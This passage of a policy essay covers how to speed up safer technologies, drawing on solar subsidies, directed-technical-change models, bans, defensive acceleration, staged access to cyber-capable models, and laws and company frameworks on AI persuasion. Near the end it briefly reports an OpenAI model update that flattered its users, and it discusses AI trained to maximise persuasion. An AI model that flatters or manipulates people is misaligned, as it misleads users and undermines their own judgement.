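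This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to build forecasting tools early. In the worked example of timing, a safeguard that nobody uses counts as one that hasn't arrived. AI forecasters have an advantage over the old prediction market, because officials can ask them to explain their reasoning or to forecast something more relevant to the decision. But nobody has shown that this makes officials act on the answer. A funder might therefore achieve more by paying one ministry to make a forecaster part of its normal procedures than by making the forecaster slightly more accurate.

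### What relying on AI does to people's own skills

People who adopt these tools may become worse at working without them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths that can become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

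Experiments on learning give firmer evidence. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave some Turkish secondary-school students a chatbot to use while they practised mathematics. These students solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. A second version, which gave hints instead of answers, raised practice scores even more, and its users did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

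Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) found a similar effect among 52 programmers learning unfamiliar software tools. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Some who asked the assistant for explanations did well, but they chose to use it that way and may have been keener to learn.

These experiments measured how well people learn a new skill over hours or weeks. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on people who use AI for years to think about policy. The nearest evidence is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 319 office workers. Those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about its work, but people often judge their own habits badly. In the mathematics experiment, the students given direct answers didn't realise they had learned less,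 so a company that relied on their ratings would have had no reason to switch to hints.

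## Past and present attempts to steer technology

Companies have little reason to sell an assistant that makes people think harder if its users rate it poorly. Anyone who wants such tools to arrive early may therefore have to make them more profitable to build. Governments have done this for solar power, the best-documented case of deliberately speeding up a safer technology.

### How solar power became cheap

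Solar panels are a substitute technology in Sandbrink and colleagues' sense, because they provide electricity without the pollution from fossil fuels. Sandberg considers them a better example of steering technology than the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Those projects probably sped up their technologies by a decade or more, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during a contest with a rival. Interest in solar power came first from worries that fossil fuels would run out, and later from concern about pollution and climate change.

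The best-known policy is the feed-in tariff, a guaranteed price for electricity from renewable sources. Grist's *Germans pay extra for clean renewable energy* (2011) describes the German version, which began in 2000 and promised producers an above-market return for 20 years. The government set different rates for different technologies and lowered them every few years as costs fell. Electricity customers paid for the scheme through a fee that was about 15% of their bills by 2011.

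Such guarantees affected sales. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) gives the example of Japan, where people bought few solar panels in 2010 and 2011. Sales rose after the government introduced a feed-in tariff following the Fukushima nuclear disaster, then fell when it cut the tariff in 2015, even though panels were still getting cheaper.

The table shows how solar panels and the factories that make them changed. The figures come from *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018).

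| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a panel per watt (2015 dollars) | $29.07 | $4.08 | $1.08 |
| Share of sunlight turned into electricity | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Typical factory's yearly output (megawatts) | 1 | 13 | 1,000 |

Costs have kept falling since. TaiyangNews' *IRENA* reports that electricity from new solar plants cost an average of $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, 89% less than in 2010. SolarQuarter (2026) attributes the fall largely to growth in manufacturing, particularly in China, and adds that the steepest reductions are ending.

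Over several decades, the price of panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever shipped has doubled. If the price starts at *C*, then after *n* doublings it is

$$C \times 0.8^{n}$$

It therefore takes about three doublings to halve the price, and ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, to cut it by 89%. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, which brings the next doubling sooner. A government could start this process by paying for early sales and later withdraw. But the pattern alone doesn't prove that sales caused the fall in price. Research unrelated to sales might have made panels cheaper, and people might have bought more because of the lower price.

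### How much of the fall policy caused

Kavlak and colleagues tried to separate the causes by writing an equation for the cost of making a solar panel, based on the price of silicon, the thickness of the silicon wafers, the size of the factory and several other measurable factors. They calculated how much each change had reduced the cost between 1980 and 2012, then judged what kind of activity had produced it. They attributed 59% of the fall to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to learning by doing, the small improvements workers make through routine production.

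They estimated that policies that expanded the market, such as feed-in tariffs, accounted for about 60% of the fall. This assumes that companies did half of the useful research, and that the policies prompted all of that half as well as all the economies of scale and learning. Companies' research then contributes 29.5%, economies of scale 22% and learning 7%, for a total of 58.5%. If companies' research had achieved nothing, the figure would be 29%.

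Both figures are calculated as if the policies created the whole market. Some people would have bought panels without a subsidy, for instance to power equipment far from the grid, so on this point the estimates are more likely to be too high than too low.

About $25 of the $28 fall in cost per watt had happened by 2001, when Germany's feed-in tariff law was only a year old. In percentage terms, costs fell slightly faster after 2001, by 11% a year compared with about 9% before. Feed-in tariffs therefore can't explain most of the early progress, which Kavlak and colleagues attribute mainly to public and private research. Larger factories became important later. This suggests a funder should pay for research while a technology is immature and subsidise purchases once companies know how to make it.

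Gerarden used a different method to estimate what subsidies for buyers achieved between 2010 and 2015. He modelled competition among 15 manufacturers with about 70% of the market for conventional panels. In the model, manufacturers decide when to invest in more efficient panels based on how much they would earn from them. He estimated that without the subsidies, people would have installed 51% less solar capacity if manufacturers had still made the same panels, and 78% less after allowing for manufacturers having less reason to improve them.

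German subsidies encouraged manufacturers to improve solar panels that they sold worldwide, and 86% of the additional installations that resulted from those improvements were outside Germany. One country can therefore speed up a technology for the whole world, as Sandberg's argument about independent funders suggests. But a government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will spend too little on this.

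Solar power is good evidence that public money can make a safer technology arrive earlier, although none of these estimates gives the number of years gained. It was easier to support than an AI adviser would be, because a government can pay for each metered unit of electricity and every manufacturer reports panel efficiency on the same scale. There is no equivalent measure of good advice. A ministry could promise to pay for accurate short-range forecasts, which can be graded with a Brier score, but paying for each policy report that officials liked would mostly encourage reports that please officials, whether or not the advice was good.

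### Why temporary support can be enough

Economists have studied how long a government has to support a safer technology before companies will develop it unaided. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that can use "clean" or "dirty" inputs, such as solar power and coal. Each year, scientists choose to improve whichever kind of technology they expect to pay better, and each improvement builds on earlier ones.

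Two forces affect this choice. An improvement is worth more when its market is larger, because more customers will use it, and when the input it helps to produce is expensive. If clean and dirty inputs can easily replace each other, market size matters more than price, and scientists keep improving whichever technology is already ahead. Coal's early lead then grows every year, even if everyone would be better off with solar power in the long run.

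In simplified form, the reward for clean research relative to dirty research is

$$\left(\frac{A_c}{A_d}\right)^{(1-\alpha)(\varepsilon-1)}$$

where *A<sub>c</sub>* and *A<sub>d</sub>* are the quality of the clean and dirty technologies, *α* is the share of machines in production and *ε* measures how easily one input can replace the other. If *ε* is above 1, the exponent is positive, so the better technology attracts more research.

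Suppose *α* is 1/3, *ε* is 3 and the clean technology is half as good as the dirty one. Clean research then pays about 40% (0.5<sup>4/3</sup>) as much as dirty research, so a government would have to multiply the reward for clean research by about 2.5 to attract scientists to it. If they then improve the clean technology by 7% a year while the dirty one stands still, the two will be equally good after about ten years, and scientists will choose clean research without a subsidy from then on.

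If the government waits ten years to act, scientists will spend that time improving the dirty technology. The clean one will then be only a quarter as good, so the government will have to multiply the reward for clean research by about six and keep up its support for about twenty years. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore conclude that delay does harm beyond the pollution it causes. They recommend combining research subsidies with a pollution tax, because a tax high enough to redirect research by itself would distort the rest of the economy too much.

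In the model, temporary support works only if the clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes. If they aren't, a better clean technology makes the economy richer, people spend part of the extra income on things that need dirty inputs, and the government has to intervene permanently. If people need both inputs together, the government can prevent a disaster only by stopping long-run growth.

This condition makes the model harder to apply to AI. A voter might use an independent adviser instead of a feed that shows her angry posts, so the two are partly substitutes. But a campaign that wants her vote has no use for an adviser that might recommend the other candidate. Subsidies could make advisers so good that companies keep improving them without help, but campaigns would still pay for better persuasion. The model therefore supports temporary funding to get epistemic tools started, but gives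 much less reason to expect that this would draw research away from persuasion.

Empirical evidence supports the model's main mechanism. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* examined car companies' patents across 80 countries. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less technology for conventional engines. Their own earlier patents and other inventors' work also influenced what they worked on next.

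Markets can also misdirect research in other fields. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) finds suggestive evidence of this in industrial automation, health care and energy, and thinks correcting it could bring large benefits. His calculations rely partly on rough estimates of how much each technology helps or harms people other than its buyers.

### How cheap gas drew research away from clean energy

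A shift towards safer technology can also reverse. In the late 2000s, American companies began extracting large amounts of natural gas from shale rock. *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2024) shows that renewable energy's share of American patents fell from 1.9% in 2009 to 0.8% in 2016. Over the same years, American inventors' yearly applications to the US patent office for renewable, nuclear and biofuel patents fell from 2,955 to 860.

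Gas produces less carbon dioxide than coal, and the researchers estimate that the boom reduced emissions from American electricity by about 4.5% in the short run. But cheap gas also made research on clean energy less profitable. In their model, emissions in 2100 are 30% to 35% higher than they would have been without the boom.

The long-run estimate depends heavily on what governments do. In the model, US support for clean energy at its pre-2021 level isn't enough to complete the switch away from fossil fuels, but the more generous support in the Inflation Reduction Act is enough if it is permanent. Congress voted in July 2025 to end much of the Act's support for solar and wind power early.

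The cost of solar power also fell by 89% after 2010, even as clean research and patents declined, because manufacturers were still building larger factories. Patent counts therefore miss much of what makes a technology useful. The same is probably true of epistemic tools, where a funder could achieve a lot by getting ministries to use existing models even if research on new ones slowed down.

Gas also illustrates the risk of tools that are only somewhat better than what they replace. A chatbot that makes fewer false claims than its rivals could satisfy most customers and leave little demand for one that also discloses what it has left out.

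### Bans that held and bans that didn't

Governments tried to slow technologies down long before they subsidised solar panels, and Sandberg finds that none of their bans was completely effective. Some still worked fairly well. In 1995 countries agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, which no army had yet used in battle. Interest in such weapons appears low, though armies have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors. Most countries also banned human reproductive cloning, though few people wanted it.

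Other bans have slowed useful research more than harmful development. Laws against recreational drugs greatly reduced scientific research on them, while criminals kept finding new drugs and new ways to make and smuggle them. Scientists need grants and legal permission, so a ban stops them more easily than it stops people who already break the law. A general ban on persuasive AI could have the same effect, because universities studying how to defend voters would obey it and people running covert campaigns wouldn't.

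A narrower rule sometimes works better. A 2006 American law stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, without outlawing online gambling itself. People could get around it, but it prevented a large American market from growing. The equivalent for AI persuasion would be to limit how campaigns reach people. The American communications regulator did something like this in February 2024 when it ruled that existing limits on automated phone calls also cover calls with AI-generated voices.

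People who ask for restrictions may also have other motives. Canada banned margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers wanted to keep out a competitor. An AI company that calls for limits on a rival's product could be right about the danger and still mainly want to protect its sales.

### Protective work that adds to the danger

Sometimes protective research is itself dangerous. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations health officials should look out for. Critics feared that the virus might escape or that someone might copy the work to make a weapon. The American government paused funding for some research of this kind from 2014 to 2017, and scientists still disagree about whether the benefits of such research justify the risk.

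Sandberg suggests developing other protection against the same danger, such as vaccines that work against a whole family of viruses. These would help whether an outbreak came from nature, an accident or an attack, and developing them needn't involve making a virus more contagious. He also mentions vaccines that would spread by themselves among wild animals. They could stop diseases before they reach people, but releasing a virus that spreads is risky even when it carries a vaccine. Vaccines that don't rely on viruses could do the same job more safely.

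Research on AI persuasion has a milder version of this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to choose the most persuasive replies, partly to find out how dangerous such training could be. Their results are valuable to regulators, but campaigns can also use them to learn which methods work. A funder who applied Sandberg's reasoning would spend more on defences against many kinds of persuasion, such as warnings and tools that show where a claim came from, and less on building stronger persuaders to test those defences.

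### Acting before anyone knows the effects

The social scientist David Collingridge described a dilemma that affects both subsidies and bans. People can easily change a new technology, but they don't yet know what effects it will have. By the time they know, companies, customers and laws have adapted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, uses the internet as an example. It began as an American defence project and then gave ordinary people much more access to information. Later, governments and others also used it to spread disinformation and restrict democratic freedoms. Few people had expected this when the internet would have been easier to redesign.

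Solar power largely avoided the dilemma because its main benefit was obvious from the start. The effects of the machine gun were misjudged by contrast. When its inventor, Hiram Maxim, was asked whether his gun would make war more terrible, he wrongly replied that it would make war impossible.

Persuasive AI falls between the two. Barnes and others foresaw the danger years before the large experiments, but many people expected AI to be most persuasive when it tailored messages to each person. In the experiments, personal information mattered much less than facts. The European Union passed a law in 2024 restricting the use of personal data to target political adverts. The law has other purposes, such as protecting privacy, but it does little about a chatbot that gives every voter the same long list of facts.

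Demos Helsinki recommends trying out rules early, while a technology is still developing, and revising them often with the people who build and use it. This makes mistakes less harmful, but someone has to measure the effects of each rule. For AI persuasion, that would mean repeating experiments whenever companies release much stronger models. The approach also does little about the second half of the dilemma, the difficulty of controlling an established technology, if companies release new models faster than governments can change their rules.

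### Defensive acceleration

The best-known current programme for steering technology is "d/acc", usually read as defensive acceleration. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed it in *My techno-optimism* (2023), partly in response to people who want all technology to advance as fast as possible. He agreed that most technology is good, but wanted people to prioritise technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. He also wanted these defences to be decentralised, so that protecting people wouldn't require giving one government or company a great deal of power.

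Buterin distinguishes defences that protect the physical world, including defences against pandemics, from those that protect computers and information. He divides the second group into cyber defence, where reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is, and information defence, where they often can't. Most people agree that someone who steals passwords is an attacker, but they may disagree about whether a political message is manipulative. For information defence, he favours tools that don't need a central authority to decide what is true, such as Community Notes and prediction markets.

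In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin accepted that speeding up defences might not be enough if very powerful AI arrives soon, and that a way to slow AI development might also be needed. He suggested making people legally liable for harm from AI systems. If that proved too weak, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to gain time to prepare.

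Forethought describes its work as a version of defensive acceleration that covers only AI and focuses on preventing existential catastrophes. It distinguishes speeding up particular applications from speeding up safer ways of building AI. For example, a system that breaks its work into steps written in ordinary language is easier to inspect than one trained end to end on its results. If developers invest in the first approach early, later systems may be built on it, much as an early lead in clean energy attracts further research. But rich companies usually choose the leading approach, and competing with them is expensive. Forethought also warns that work on a new approach may speed up AI in general more than work on an application.

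Ought tried to give process-based training a head start, but companies chose outcome-based training anyway, which is a reason for caution. A funder would be more likely to succeed with an approach that is both safer and good enough to compete.

### Earlier access for cyber defenders

Cybersecurity is the fullest test of these ideas so far. Finding a flaw in a program helps both the programmer who wants to fix it and the criminal who wants to break in. AI developers can't easily build a model that helps only the programmer, but they can release a model to programmers first.

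A proposal from 2025 calls this "differential access". It offers developers three options, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities are:

| Option | Who gets access | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Nearly everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Discounts for start-ups that protect power stations and hospitals |
| Manage access | Users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Security researchers who look for flaws in widely used free software |
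| Deny by default | A few trusted organisations | A government team that runs simulated attacks for others |

The third option can still help people who never use the model. A hospital with no security staff can't do much with a tool that finds software flaws, but it benefits if its software supplier uses the tool. Developers should therefore favour defenders whose work protects many others, and help them adopt the tools as well as give them permission. If developers refuse all requests that could help an attacker, defenders fall behind criminals who use stolen models or freely available ones that are nearly as good.

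Early access to a model helps defenders only if their lead is long enough for repairs to be installed. Suppose defenders get a model six months before attackers have anything similar. They take one month to find a flaw and two to write a repair, and their customers take another two to install it, which leaves a month to spare. If attackers catch up after three months, the repair exists but nobody has installed it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. In that case, faster installation would protect more people than a better model for finding flaws.

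In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each restricted access to a leading model, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra respectively. A restricted release can't show by itself whether defenders gained more than attackers, because no one can observe what would have happened if everyone had got the model at once. Companies could learn more by giving some randomly chosen software projects access a few months before others and comparing how many serious flaws attackers later exploit in each group. They would also need to count unrepaired flaws, since a programme that finds many flaws can look successful even when programmers are too busy to fix them.

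The approach would be harder to apply to persuasion. A software update fixes a flaw for every customer who installs it, but there is no similar way to protect millions of voters from a persuasive argument. Fact-checkers and election officials with early access to a new model could still find out which false claims it makes most often and prepare corrections, or learn to recognise accounts that use it.

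### Who pays for epistemic tools

Published funding programmes for epistemic AI tools are often about a thousandth the size of American subsidies for solar power, or less. The American government spent $5.3 billion on subsidies for solar electricity in the 2013 fiscal year alone, according to Gerarden. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, and some of the teams used AI to help people deliberate. In 2025 the Cosmos Institute, which supports work on AI and philosophy, and FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, announced $1 million in grants for AI projects that help people seek the truth.

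These sums don't include what companies spend on their own research assistants or what investors put into start-ups such as Elicit. They also aren't directly comparable with solar subsidies, because software needs no factories. If each experiment cost as much as Jeffrey Liang's winning forecasting bot, $1 million could pay for hundreds of them, though it wouldn't pay for training a leading general model.

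Sandberg adds a condition that favours epistemic tools. Following Sarewitz and Nelson, he says that research is most likely to solve a social problem when it improves an existing standard technology. Solar manufacturers spent decades improving the same basic silicon panel. Developers of epistemic tools can likewise build on general language models that other companies have paid for, but so can people who build persuasion tools.

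Governments could also support these tools by buying them. The British government already uses Consult to sort replies to its consultations. A promise to buy accurate forecasting tools for several years would give companies a more reliable market than a single grant would. A feed-in tariff created such a market for solar power. Governments would need to reward measured accuracy on questions that officials face, because companies would otherwise improve their tools on whichever questions were easiest to score.

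### Laws and company policies on persuasion

The European Union has gone furthest in restricting manipulative AI by law. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques if those techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

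These conditions leave most persuasion legal, and the Act says that ordinary lawful advertising isn't manipulation in itself. The ban would probably cover a chatbot that invents evidence to persuade someone to stop taking necessary medicine. It probably wouldn't cover one that wins votes with a long series of mostly accurate claims, even though this was among the most effective methods in the experiments. A regulator would also struggle to show that a particular voter would have decided differently, because researchers can measure the effect only as an average over many people. The ban therefore limits the worst uses but does little to slow the development of persuasive skill.

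OpenAI used to treat persuasion as a danger to measure before releasing a model. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company deals with severe risks, listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and AI that acts autonomously. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion, the model's highest rating in any category.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. The new version covers only abilities that could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm also has to be measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of people who misuse them.

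Critics objected to this relaxation. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that it seemed a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Later that month, OpenAI, which had no test for flattery, released a GPT-4o update that flattered its users.

The experiments give both sides some support. In the largest one, more than half of AI's effect on people's opinions had faded after a month, which partly fits OpenAI's view that the harm can usually be undone. But if voters change their minds back after an election, the result still stands. Researchers have also shown that persuasion can be measured, in some ways more easily than the danger from weapons, because they can safely test it on thousands of people.

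Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its safety framework. It was concerned about models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The two companies' policies concern much the same ability, and each company remains free to change its policy again.
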